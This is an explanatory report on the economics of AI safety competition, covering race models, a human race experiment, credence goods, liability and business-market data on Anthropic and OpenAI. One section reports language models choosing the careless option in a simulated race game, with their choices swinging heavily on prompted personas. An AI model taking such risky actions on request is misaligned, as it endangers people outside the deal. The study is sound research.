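A laboratory that cuts its research share from 50% to 10% is much less likely to win the prize, but its expected payoff barely falls because it is more likely to survive to benefit from what it gets. Its rivals gain the same extra safety and a better chance of the prize, so the laboratory falls far behind them. Whether its owners see that as a disadvantage depends on whether they care about the laboratory's value or its rank.

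This result depends on the 75% figure, which Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If early arrival were just as valuable but less dangerous, the same cut would improve the chance of survival less, and the firm would lose more by making it. Gan also set κ so that racing laboratories would choose to use half their computing power for research. The model therefore shows how strong the prize must be if they race that hard, but can't explain why they do. It leaves out revenue from customers along the way and requires each laboratory to choose one research share and keep it. Gan describes the numbers as illustrative.

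In the same model, racing laboratories speed up when each month of safety research becomes more productive. In most of Gan's cases, this cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk that the improvement would otherwise bring.

### People in a simulated race

The mathematical models rely on assumptions about how decision-makers behave. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people make similar decisions. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Pairs of participants played rival companies and chose SAFE or UNSAFE in each round. The payoffs were the same as in the first table (1, 0.6, 2.4 and 2). SAFE moved a company forward one step, and UNSAFE moved it one and a half. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company that was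 ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the points.

Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds the player had chosen UNSAFE, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The table shows the rate of UNSAFE choices from the second round on and the points a player could expect from a nine-round race, the average length under these rules.

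| Maximum risk | UNSAFE choices | Both always SAFE | Both always UNSAFE | One UNSAFE round against an always-SAFE rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 55.8% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 56.4% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

At the highest risk, a pair that was always careless could expect to earn about an eighth as much as a careful pair, yet players still chose UNSAFE more than half the time. They may have done so because a single UNSAFE round was enough to win the whole prize against a careful rival, and even in the 90% group it added only a 10% chance of a setback (last column).

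Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that participants would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but participants were not. A separate test of each person's appetite for risk also did not predict how carelessly that person played. The 10% group chose UNSAFE somewhat more often than the others, but the researchers added that group after seeing how the first participants behaved.

The opponent's previous choice was a much better predictor. In the simpler versions of the analysis, a player whose opponent had chosen UNSAFE in the previous round had more than twice the odds of choosing it too. This fits the fear that carelessness spreads from firm to firm. However, the researchers looked for this pattern only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn that it does not prove one player's choice caused the other's.

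The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen SAFE in the previous round, each step by which a player trailed raised the odds of choosing UNSAFE by about a third. This result is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it isn't significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen UNSAFE, the estimated effect was reversed, with those further ahead slightly more likely to choose UNSAFE again. The experiment is consistent with the idea that a company cuts corners when it falls behind, but doesn't establish it.

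### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) repeated the two-player game with seven language models in place of people. Over the first five rounds, people chose UNSAFE 56% of the time. The rate for the models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose UNSAFE less often than people did, at 22% and 33%. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54%.

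The models played very differently from one another, which the averages hide. Claude Opus 5 chose UNSAFE almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. The researchers had predicted roughly this response in people but did not find it. GPT-5-nano hardly reacted to the risk. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of Claude Sonnet 5's choices, as it was of people's, but it was a weak predictor of GPT-5-nano's.

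Falling behind had no consistent effect on how often the models chose UNSAFE. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose it 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. When told to act as a risk-seeking executive, it chose UNSAFE 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. This reversal may occur because careless players move faster and so are more likely to be in the lead. Position made almost no difference for GPT-5.4-nano.

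The instructions affected choices far more than the position did. Among models that received the full range of instructions, changing the executive from very cautious to very bold raised the rate of UNSAFE choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. A company that let an AI agent advise it on a race would therefore get advice that depended heavily on how the company had described itself.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only on an eighth, much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. That model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out the effect of a move on the state of the race only 22% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison may do better. Until someone checks, their choices are better evidence of how prompts affect language models than of how companies behave.

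### Changing the assumptions

Fudenberg and Koh study two firms, but the actual race has at least half a dozen serious competitors. Most of the theory suggests that more competitors make restraint harder. In Gan's model, two laboratories devote 11% of their computing power to capability research, three devote 50%, and four devote 95%, the most the model allows. But if each extra laboratory adds its own danger rather than dividing a fixed amount, Gan finds that each may race less hard as others join, though the total risk still rises in the cases he calculates. More firms also make joint pacing more fragile, since a single firm that keeps racing can push the frontier above the safety threshold for everyone.

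In the pacing model, both firms also know how dangerous AI is and agree about it, but actual estimates differ widely. Gan uses 75% in his main scenario, and also cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys in which the typical AI researcher gives 5% to 10%. These figures answer somewhat different questions, but the disagreement is large enough to matter. Suppose, in the earlier example, that one firm believes the effective hazard is 0.9 and the other believes it is 0.4. The second firm values racing at 1/2.4, or 0.417, and pacing at 0.4, so it will race whatever the first firm does or promises. Evidence about the danger could change its mind, which gives a careful company a commercial reason to publish what it finds.

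A firm's incentive to be careful depends as much on who a disaster would hurt as on how likely it is. In the experiment with people, a disaster could hurt only a careless player who won or tied, so each player had a selfish reason to be careful. That is closer to a product failure than to a catastrophe. In the pacing model, a rival's mistake can ruin a careful firm, so the firm's own caution protects it only partly. Many real accidents fall between these extremes. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, hurt both OpenAI and the victim, while Anthropic went on selling Claude. Han and colleagues found that their main results held when a setback also hit the other firms in the race. But their model, like most of the others, does not include people outside the industry.

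The firms in these models care only about profit, which is probably the assumption that matters most for an ethical company. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing becomes easier if firms give some weight to the harm a disaster does to society. In their framework, a firm that weighed this harm as heavily as the loss of its own future would act roughly as if the hazard were twice as high. At a hazard of 0.4, two selfish firms would race, but two firms that weighed social harm this way would act as if the hazard were 0.8 and could pace together.

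Restraint is harder for an ethical firm when its rival is selfish. To slow down against a rival that will never stop racing, the firm has to act as if the hazard were above 1, which means giving harm to others at least one and a half times the weight of its own loss. Even then, its restraint keeps the world safe only until the rival catches up. After that, the rival sets the frontier, and staying behind no longer lowers the risk.

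Customers have no ethical preferences in these models either. They reward only capability, so a careful firm can never charge more or win a sale because of its caution. In the first table, a buyer willing to pay 1.4 extra per round for a SAFE product would cancel the whole advantage of carelessness.

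## The economics of selling an ethical product

A careful firm may struggle to charge extra for caution, even when buyers are willing to pay for it, because rivals can copy its safeguards and buyers often cannot check whether those safeguards work.

Buyers who dislike harming others may pay more for a product that avoids harm. Businesses may also pay more out of self-interest for a product with fewer accidents, because they bear the loss if a chatbot insults their clients or an agent deletes their files.

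Employees can reward restraint too. *Retailing public goods* (Besley and Ghatak, 2007) points out that workers who care about a cause will accept lower wages from a firm that contributes to it. For a leading AI company, the saving would be small. If each of Anthropic's 5,300 employees gave up $20,000 a year, the company would save $106 million, about 0.16% of a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Keeping employees longer is probably worth more than the pay cut, since a researcher who leaves may take years of experience to a competitor.

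A record of caution may also persuade regulators to trust a firm and write lighter rules, but it can instead make officials suspicious of the firm's motives. In October 2025 David Sacks, who led AI policy at the White House, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning an attempt to bend the rules in the company's favour. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged Clark to be sincere. The suspicion still has some economic logic, because a firm that already pays for a safeguard loses little when the law makes its competitors pay for it too.

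### Two firms and one safeguard

Suppose two firms sell the same AI assistant to 100 buyers at cost. A safeguard would add $5 to the cost of each unit. Thirty buyers would pay up to $20 extra for it, and the other 70 would pay nothing extra.

If only one firm offers the safeguard, it can charge the full premium of 20 and earn 30 × (20 − 5) = 450. If its rival then copies the safeguard and both keep the premium at 20, they split the 30 buyers and earn 225 each. But either firm could win all 30 buyers by charging 19, which would earn it 420, so the premium tends to fall towards 5. At a premium of 5, neither firm makes a profit, and the buyers keep the 450 that the first firm used to earn.

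A rival might instead copy the claim and skip the safeguard. If buyers believe both firms, the honest firm earns 225 and the dishonest one earns 15 × 20 = 300, because it does not pay for a safeguard. The dishonest firm can also take all 30 buyers by cutting its premium to 4, which the honest firm cannot match without a loss.

| | Premium | Careful firm's profit | Rival's profit | Buyers with a real safeguard |
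|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the careful firm has the safeguard | 20 | 450 | 0 | 30 |
| Rival copies it and keeps the price | 20 | 225 | 225 | 30 |
| Rival copies it and a price war follows | 5 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Rival copies only the claim and keeps the price | 20 | 225 | 300 | 15 |
| Rival copies only the claim and undercuts | 4 | 0 | 120 | 0 |

Suspicion also hurts the honest firm, because a buyer who thinks that half of all such claims are false will pay at most 10 for either product.

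The careful firm risked little here because it had no profit to lose. Suppose instead that each firm earns a profit of 30 a unit from 50 buyers, or 1,500 in all. The careful firm puts the safeguard in everything it sells, and the 70 indifferent buyers all choose the rival because they dislike the false refusals. The careful firm keeps the other 30 buyers and earns 45 a unit from them, 15 more than before. Its profit falls by a tenth to 1,350, while its rival earns 2,100. Losing the indifferent buyers matters less when the ordinary profit is lower. At 10 a unit, the same decision would raise the careful firm's profit from 500 to 750.

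### Competition and the price of principles

Besley and Ghatak find the same loss of profit in a general model. They treat a company's good works as a public good, which benefits everyone who values it whether or not they paid for it, as clean air does. Each firm chooses a price and how much of the public good, θ, to supply with each unit sold. The product costs *c* to make, and each unit of the public good costs α. With free entry and equal costs, firms that serve indifferent buyers charge *c* and contribute nothing, while firms that serve caring buyers charge *c* + αθ. The premium exactly covers the contribution, so ethical firms survive but earn no more than the others.

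Competition therefore need not drive ethical products out of the market, but it leaves the contribution too small. Let *f*(*G*) be the benefit that each of *n* caring buyers gets from the total contribution *G*, and *f*′(*G*) the marginal benefit. The market supplies the total at which *f*′(*G*) = α, whereas the best total satisfies *nf*′(*G*) = α, because all *n* buyers benefit from each addition. If the benefit grows with the logarithm of *G*, the market supplies only 1/*n* of the best amount, or about 3% with 30 caring buyers. All the caring buyers could be better off if every ethical firm raised its standard, but any firm could then attract them with a slightly lower price and a smaller contribution.

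Competition may also weaken the owners' principles. *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (Shleifer, 2004) gives the example of child labour. A factory that hires children can cut its prices, which forces its competitors to cut theirs and reduces their owners' incomes. Shleifer assumes that people buy more ethical conduct as they get richer, so these poorer owners become less willing to pay for it, and some start hiring children too. The practice can spread even if nobody is unusually greedy. Appeals to conscience work better on a firm that stays profitable despite competition, such as Nike, whose brand lets it charge more.

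Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, find instead that stronger competition need not weaken ethical restraint. Suppose an owner values avoiding a harm at 6 per sale, and the safeguard costs 1 per sale to run and makes the product worth 3 less to buyers. The owner can cut the price by 3 and keep every customer, giving up 4 per sale for something worth 6. This is worthwhile however strong the competition is. Stronger competition means that a firm loses more customers if it doesn't cut its price, but it also lowers profit margins, so the firm loses less profit on each lost customer. The two effects cancel if prices can move freely, the safeguard costs the same per unit at any scale, and owners care about harm in proportion to what they sell.

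The disagreement is mostly about the 6, the value the owner places on acting ethically. Shleifer expects it to shrink as the owner's income falls, while Dewatripont and Tirole hold it fixed. But they too find that a highly ethical firm may have to imitate its rivals when it is close to breaking even, because an owner who earns only 3 per sale cannot keep giving up 4. A leading AI developer with a strong model and loyal customers can therefore keep to principles that a struggling one cannot.

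Shleifer hopes that competition will improve conduct in the long run, because it makes societies wealthier and wealthy societies demand better behaviour. A long-run improvement does little to help a careful AI company if its rivals can overtake it within months.

### Claims that buyers cannot check

Economists classify products by how buyers learn their quality. Buyers can inspect a search good, such as clothes, before paying, and can judge an experience good, such as wine, after consuming it (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011, *The Economics of Credence Goods*). Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term "credence good" in 1973 for a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. For example, a patient who recovers from an operation may never learn whether it was necessary.

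AI safety is partly a credence good. Customers soon notice false refusals and common mistakes, but they learn little about the risk of rare disasters. Suppose a safeguard cuts the annual chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. The chance of going five years without an accident is then about 95% with the safeguard and 90% without it, so customers can infer little from a clean record about whether a company has the safeguard.

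*AI Certification* (2021) separates credence attributes, which an organised outside body could assess by collecting data, from "Potemkin" attributes, which can be assessed only with inside information. For example, an independent tester can measure how often a model helps with dangerous requests, but only someone with access to Anthropic's records could confirm that the company discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview.

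Reputation keeps a firm honest only if lying puts enough future profit at risk. Besley and Ghatak suppose that customers catch a cheating firm with probability *q* in each period and then never pay it a premium again. If the safeguard costs *k* per unit, and profit next year is worth β times the same profit today, honesty pays when

premium ≥ *k*(1 + (1 − β)/(*q*β)).

With the safeguard from the example, which costs 5, and β at 0.9, the smallest premium that keeps a firm honest is as follows.

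| Yearly chance of catching a cheat | Smallest honest premium | Yearly profit from 30 buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.1 | 33 |
| 10% | 10.6 | 167 |
| 3.7% | 20 | 450 |
| 2% | 32.8 | No sales, since buyers will pay only 20 |

A firm whose premium has fallen to 5 loses nothing by lying, so a well-informed buyer will not believe it. The extra profit in the table gives the firm a reason to keep its promise, though the firm may first have to spend as much on building its reputation as it later earns from it.

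Audits can raise the chance of catching a cheat. If they raised it from 2% to 10%, companies would be able to sell the safeguard in the table. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) proposed giving outside auditors secure access to a developer's private information to check its claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that publishing more information is not enough, because many of the details are hard for non-experts to interpret and should stay confidential. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for external review of the company's risk reports.

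Buyers also have to trust the auditor. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of TRUSTe, later TrustARC, which often certified websites' privacy policies without checking them.

A firm can also send what economists call a costly signal, a sacrifice too expensive for a dishonest competitor to make. In the two-firm example, an honest firm that expects to be the only seller of its safeguard for ten years would earn 4,500 over that time. A dishonest firm that expects to be exposed after two years would earn 600 a year, or 1,200 in total. Giving up 2,000 at the start would therefore be worthwhile only for the honest firm.

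According to Perrigo, many people in AI safety saw Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude as this kind of signal. But a sacrifice is less convincing if it could have another motive. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays Amodei's list of Anthropic's sacrifices, which includes the Mythos delay, the clash with the Pentagon and a 5% stock contribution to a public benefit fund. Amodei conceded that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each one.

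Liability gives buyers a more direct reason to believe a claim. Suppose a careful firm's product has a 1% chance of causing an accident, a careless firm's product has a 3% chance, and each firm promises to pay the buyer 1,000 for an accident. The promise costs the careful firm an average of 10 per unit and the careless firm 30. At a premium of 20, the careful firm still earns 5 after paying 5 for its safeguard, while the careless firm loses 10.

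An experiment on credence goods with 936 participants also supports liability. In theory, these markets work well if sellers are liable for inadequate service or if buyers can verify what service they received. *The Economics of Credence Goods* found that liability was crucial, while verifiability had only a minor effect. Reputation also had little effect. Competition lowered prices but did not make the market more efficient when sellers were free to provide inadequate service. Requiring a company to pay when a safeguard fails may therefore achieve more than an audit that only confirms the safeguard exists.

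A seller's promise to its buyers does not cover outsiders, who usually have to rely on the law for compensation. The European Commission withdrew its proposed directive on AI liability in October 2025, according to *Insuring the Fallback* (2026).

Holding a firm liable for all the harm it causes can make it too cautious. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies when firms release AI that may prove unsafe. A firm ignores both the harm it does not have to pay for and the benefits that customers get beyond what they pay. If those benefits are twice the firm's profit, a firm without competitors has the right incentive when it is liable for only a third of the harm. With two firms and an advantage to being first, however, even well-designed liability may not prevent them from releasing too early.

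### Whose safety the buyer is paying for

Buyers have more reason to pay for their own safety than for other people's. Let *H* be the harm that a safeguard prevents per sale, *s* the share of that harm that would fall on the buyer, and *w* the weight the buyer gives to other people's losses compared with their own. The most the buyer would pay is

*H*(*s* + *w*(1 − *s*)).

Suppose *H* is 20 and the safeguard costs 5. A selfish buyer would pay up to 20 for the safeguard if all the harm would fall on them, but only up to 2 if a tenth of it would. In the second case, a buyer would pay enough to cover the cost only if they gave a stranger's loss at least a sixth of the weight of their own.

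A company that uses an AI agent wants it to follow instructions and keep passwords secret. The same company gains almost nothing from a classifier that stops someone else from designing a pathogen, and the classifier sometimes blocks the company's own legitimate requests. Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance would have protected citizens who were not party to the Pentagon contract, and the Pentagon wanted the limit removed.

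Some safeguards protect both customers and outsiders. When Anthropic's monitoring detects stolen credentials, the company can stop a criminal from attacking outsiders and warn the customer whose account the criminal is using. A firm may be able to sell protection for outsiders as part of a product that also protects the buyer.

### Safety in the supply chain

Many customers of an AI developer are companies that build products on its model. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) examines who pays for safety when one provider supplies several competing firms. The paper's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies, not the provider, face the fines and reputational damage from such mistakes, but the provider can charge more for a safer model.

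The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each firm over a fee. Each firm can add training of its own before they all compete for customers. If *S* is the effective amount of safety data behind a firm's model, the firm's cost per unit of output is

*a* + *b*/*S* raised to the power β,

where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* measures how expensive the remaining accidents are, and β, a different quantity from the one in the reputation formula, measures how quickly more data reduces them.

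A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can expand and take sales from its competitors. Because part of its gain comes at their expense, competing firms invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profit.

The table shows levels of *S* calculated from Tsoy's formulas, scaled so that 100 is the level that maximises the industry's profit when there are two firms. The calculations assume that the products are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), that β is 1, and that the firms do some of the safety training themselves.

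| Competing firms | Level they choose | Best for industry profit | Best for industry and customers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 115 | 100 | 132 |
| 5 | 95 | 63 | 99 |
| 10 | 77 | 38 | 74 |

With two or five firms, investment is higher than is best for the industry, but too low once the benefits customers get from more and cheaper products are included. Even the last column leaves out direct harm to customers from accidents. Firms also invest less when they have more competitors, because each firm sells less and so gains less from reducing its costs.

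The provider may invest too little in safety training. Its training makes every customer's product safer, but it has to bargain with each firm separately and gets only part of the benefit. Suppose it captures half of the gains through a subscription, and the usefulness of its data to the firms grows with the square root of the amount. As long as the firms still do some training themselves, the provider uses only about a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. Together, the firms would gain by paying for more, but no single firm has enough reason to. Transferring some of the firms' existing liability to the provider would not help in this model, because the provider would recover the cost through higher fees.

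Tsoy's model covers smaller mistakes that cost the firms money and become rarer with more training data, but it leaves out catastrophic risk. A travel agency has good reason to pay for sound advice on refunds, and almost none to pay for preventing another customer of the same provider from attacking a power grid. In the model, extra safety training also never makes a product less useful, so there are no false refusals. The model's encouraging result about competition applies mainly to safeguards that protect the firms paying for them.

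### The race to the top

Anthropic's leaders hope that rivals will copy its safeguards, even though imitation removes the advantage. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". A careful firm adopts a practice that customers, recruits or officials value, and its competitors adopt it too to avoid losing their support. The first firm no longer stands out, but the practice has spread, and the firm can try again with another. Perrigo reports that Amodei also hopes such commitments will eventually inspire binding regulation.

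For this to work, the people rivals want to please must care about the practice and be able to see it. Copying it must cost a rival less than ignoring it, and the rival must adopt the practice rather than only claim to. A profit-seeking firm also needs time to recover its costs before it is copied. Suppose the firm in the two-firm example spends 900 on developing the safeguard, then earns 450 a year from it until its rival copies it. *Don't rely on a race to the top* notes that Meta published a safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did. With the same delay, the firm would earn about 640 and end up with a loss of about 260. A long enough delay would make the safeguard profitable, but the safeguard would also spread more slowly. Anthropic might accept the loss to influence other companies, but a firm interested only in profit would not.

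Imitation is hard to prove. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* suggests that the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind may resemble Anthropic's partly because all three faced similar pressure from regulators. Altman's promise to match Anthropic's offer to outside evaluators is a clearer case of imitation. Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's September essay, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*, but endorsing an essay requires little of them.

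The race to the top works best for faults that customers notice. When users complain that a model is unreliable, its developer hurries to fix it, and a competitor with the same fault then has to fix it too. Safeguards that protect people other than the customer are less likely to spread this way. In the two-firm example, 70 of the 100 buyers will not pay even 5 for a safeguard, so they still have none after the rival copies it, and anyone who wants to misuse the product can buy the version without the safeguard.

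One developer that ignores the practice can also undo much of the benefit. Anthropic made a similar argument in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause dangerous development unilaterally. It warned in its new policy that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

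*Don't rely on a race to the top* therefore argues for "lifting up the floor", which means setting a minimum that every developer must meet. In the example, a law requiring the safeguard would also cover the other 70 buyers, none of whom would choose to pay the 5 it costs each of them.

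## Evidence on whether buyers, employees and investors reward restraint

In the two-firm example, 30 of every 100 buyers would pay extra for a safeguard. Nobody has measured that share for AI, but marketing researchers have often measured it for goods such as coffee, seafood and cleaning products.

### What people say they would pay

*The Role of the Beneficiary in Willingness to Pay* (Tully and Winer, 2014) pooled the results of 83 research papers on socially responsible products. According to NYU Stern, the business school where both authors worked, 60% of consumers would pay a premium for such products, and the average premium was about 17% of the price. More people would pay a premium, and the premium was larger, when the practice helped people rather than animals or the environment. Certification raised what consumers would pay by 7%.

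These results support the view that ethics can set a company apart from its competitors. The share of willing buyers is twice the 30% in the example, and most AI safeguards protect people. The effect of certification also suggests that buyers value outside evidence for claims they cannot check themselves.

Buyers can tell a researcher they would pay more without spending anything. Suppose a safeguard adds 5% to the price of a product, and buyers say they would pay 17% extra. The firm covers the safeguard's cost only if buyers actually pay at least 5/17, or about 30%, of the extra amount they stated.

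Buyers probably reward restraint less than they say they will in surveys. People like to appear generous, and a question about working conditions draws attention to something a hurried shopper might never consider. In a business, the employee who cares about ethics may not be the one who approves the budget. An AI buyer also has to weigh a safeguard against large differences in quality and price, which survey questions usually leave out.

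Surveys of trust in AI show a similar gap between attitudes and behaviour. In 2025 the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About two thirds said they used AI regularly, but fewer than half were willing to trust it. Distrust evidently doesn't stop people from using AI. The questions were about AI in general, so the answers don't show whether people would switch to a more careful company.

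### A market experiment with real money

Experiments with real payments avoid the problem that people can say they would pay more without having to do so. *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (Bartling, Weber and Yao, 2015) describes a laboratory market in which some participants acted as firms and others as consumers. Firms could make a product cheaply, which took money from a third party, or at a higher cost, which reduced the harm. In the working paper by Bartling and Weber (2013), the costlier method removed the harm entirely.

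In the first study, in Switzerland, many consumers and firms kept avoiding the product that harmed a third party, and the responsible product sold at a higher price. This behaviour mostly persisted over time, and also when the researchers added more competing sellers or gave consumers less information. A second study found that such behaviour was much less common in China. In both countries, people showed less concern for the third party in the market than when they made a similar choice outside a market.

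This is the best evidence that some buyers will pay for safeguards that protect strangers, which selfish buyers have the least reason to want. It also seems reliable, since FORRT's database of repeated experiments lists a successful 2019 replication of *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*. The replication also found that it made little difference whether the harm fell on one person or was spread over many. That is encouraging for AI, where a harm such as a loss of trust in online information is spread thinly over many people.

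However, the products in the experiment were identical apart from the harm they caused, and participants knew from the rules what that harm was. A company choosing between Claude and ChatGPT has to compare two different products and can only guess how much harm either might do. The experiment therefore shows a preference for responsible products, but not that this preference is strong enough to decide which AI model a business buys.

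### Ramp's count of customers

Ramp's monthly index is the longest public series on what American businesses buy from AI companies. It covers more than 70,000 businesses and counts a business as an AI company's customer if the business pays for a subscription or metered use. The table gives the figures as Ramp first published them, starting with *Anthropic's breakout month*, which covers January, and ending with Kharazian's letter on October.

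| Month in 2026 | Paying Anthropic | Paying OpenAI | Anthropic's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 19.5% | 35.9% | −16.4 |
| April | 34.4% | 32.3% | 2.1 |
| May (new method) | 41.0% | 39.5% | 1.5 |
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% | 2.9 |
| July | 43.5% | 39.7% | 3.8 |
| August | 43.8% | 39.8% | 4.0 |
| September | 43.8% | 40.6% | 3.2 |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | 4.2 |

Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* reported that Anthropic gained 2.5 points in May and OpenAI lost 0.1. The table shows a 6.6-point difference for Anthropic because that report also introduced a new method, which captures more spending by large customers. Subtracting the monthly changes from the May figures gives about 38.5% for Anthropic and 39.6% for OpenAI in April under the new method. By that method, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in May, rather than in April as Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business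 adoption* (2026) reported.

Anthropic has led in every month since. In August, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reported that OpenAI was growing faster than Anthropic in the third quarter. Anthropic's lead in customers grew slightly in August, shrank in September and recovered in October.

Ramp's index leaves out many of the biggest corporations and includes an unusually large number of technology companies. In August about 56% of Ramp's customers paid for AI, while only 22% of firms in a US Census Bureau survey said they used it, according to Inc. Russia (2026). The two figures measure different things, but a gap that large suggests Ramp's customers are unusually keen on AI. Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026) points out that Ramp also shares many investors with Anthropic. Even so, Ramp's economist has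 published a series on the weakness of AI spending, in which Anthropic's best model fared badly.

OpenAI had a clearer lead in surveys of larger companies, at least around the start of the year. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, by the venture capital firm a16z, found that OpenAI received about 56% of large companies' spending on AI models. It also cites a panel of about 1,000 medium-sized and large companies, of which about 85% used OpenAI and 55% used Anthropic. Anthropic was gaining on both measures.

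### Where the money went

A count of customers gives a company that spends $20 a month the same weight as one that spends $2 million. 1% of businesses account for 80% of the money that Ramp's customers spend on OpenAI and Anthropic, so a few of these businesses could cut their spending sharply without changing the count. They can do so easily because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from metered use, which brought in $13.1 billion of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026).

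Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* reports that in mid-September Kharazian saw Ramp's customers spending more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time since December. Anthropic was narrowly ahead again by the end of the week. Ramp's customers spent 13% less on metered use of Anthropic's models in September than in August.

The change was larger on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers use many companies' models. OpenRouter examined about 120,000 companies that use Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools. Anthropic's share of their spending on the two developers fell from three quarters at the beginning of 2026 to about half by September. OpenRouter says most of this spending comes from startups built around AI, with some from older technology companies and large enterprises.

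A falling share does not have to mean falling sales. If these companies spent a total of *T*₁ on the two developers in January and *T*₂ in September, Anthropic's revenue from them fell only if

0.5*T*₂ < 0.75*T*₁.

Anthropic therefore earned more from them in September than in January if their total spending grew by over 50%. At exactly 50% growth, OpenAI's revenue from them would have tripled, from a quarter of the January total to three quarters of it. The figures are good evidence that OpenAI gained much more than Anthropic, but not that Anthropic lost revenue.

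Anthropic did better on a similar service run by the software company Vercel. TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* (2026) reports that Anthropic received 65.1% of spending there in July and more than 60% in every month since December. It supplied only 30% of the tokens, the small units of text by which developers charge, so its customers paid about 4.4 times as much per token as other developers' customers did on average. The July figure predates OpenAI's September release of GPT-6 Astra, so it may not conflict with OpenRouter's later figure.

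Even OpenRouter's figures can change quickly. On November 30, its users spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026), though one day's spending does not establish a trend.

### Ethics, price, quality and capacity

Anthropic's share of Ramp's customers rose fastest in the months around its refusal of the Pentagon's terms, but businesses had begun switching earlier. Its share grew from about one in 25 to one in five in the year to January. VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026) reports that by February, Anthropic was winning about 70% of the cases in which a first-time buyer chose between it and OpenAI. Amodei's public refusal came too late in the month to explain much of that result. Consumers did respond to the refusal,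 and they sent Claude to the top of Apple's App Store.

The quality of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, is a more likely explanation. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Kharazian could assign to a department. Engineers can test within an afternoon whether a model writes working code, but they cannot test whether its maker is responsible.

Most of Anthropic's new customers kept paying OpenAI. In January about 16% of Ramp's customers paid both companies, or roughly four fifths of those who paid Anthropic. Buyers who wanted to punish OpenAI for its conduct would probably have cancelled, but those who wanted a second model, or a better one for some tasks, had no reason to.

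Anthropic's success in the spring then created a shortage of computing power, which led to the outages and limits on use. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* reports that in May Anthropic began metering subscribers' use of outside agent tools separately, while OpenAI offered new business customers two months of free Codex. Some Claude users said they were switching. Any market share Anthropic lost this way had nothing to do with its ethics, since it would have sold these customers more if it had had the chips.

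By summer, price had become buyers' main concern. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) found that the average price per million tokens had fallen 41%, from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in early September, as OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices. Some businesses had told staff to use cheaper models by default. David Zhu, who runs the software startup Reevo, did not mention either company's principles when he told the Wall Street Journal (in a report carried by Hindustan Times) that his company was moving from Anthropic to OpenAI to save money and rely less on one supplier.

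Fable 5's biggest handicap was its price of roughly $10 per million tokens, twice that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis* reports that in its first month of full sale, Fable 5 made up 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on its models. Sol made up about a quarter of both the tokens businesses bought from OpenAI and their spending on its models. A firm can't count on businesses to pay much extra for a careful model if many of them would not pay double for the best one available.

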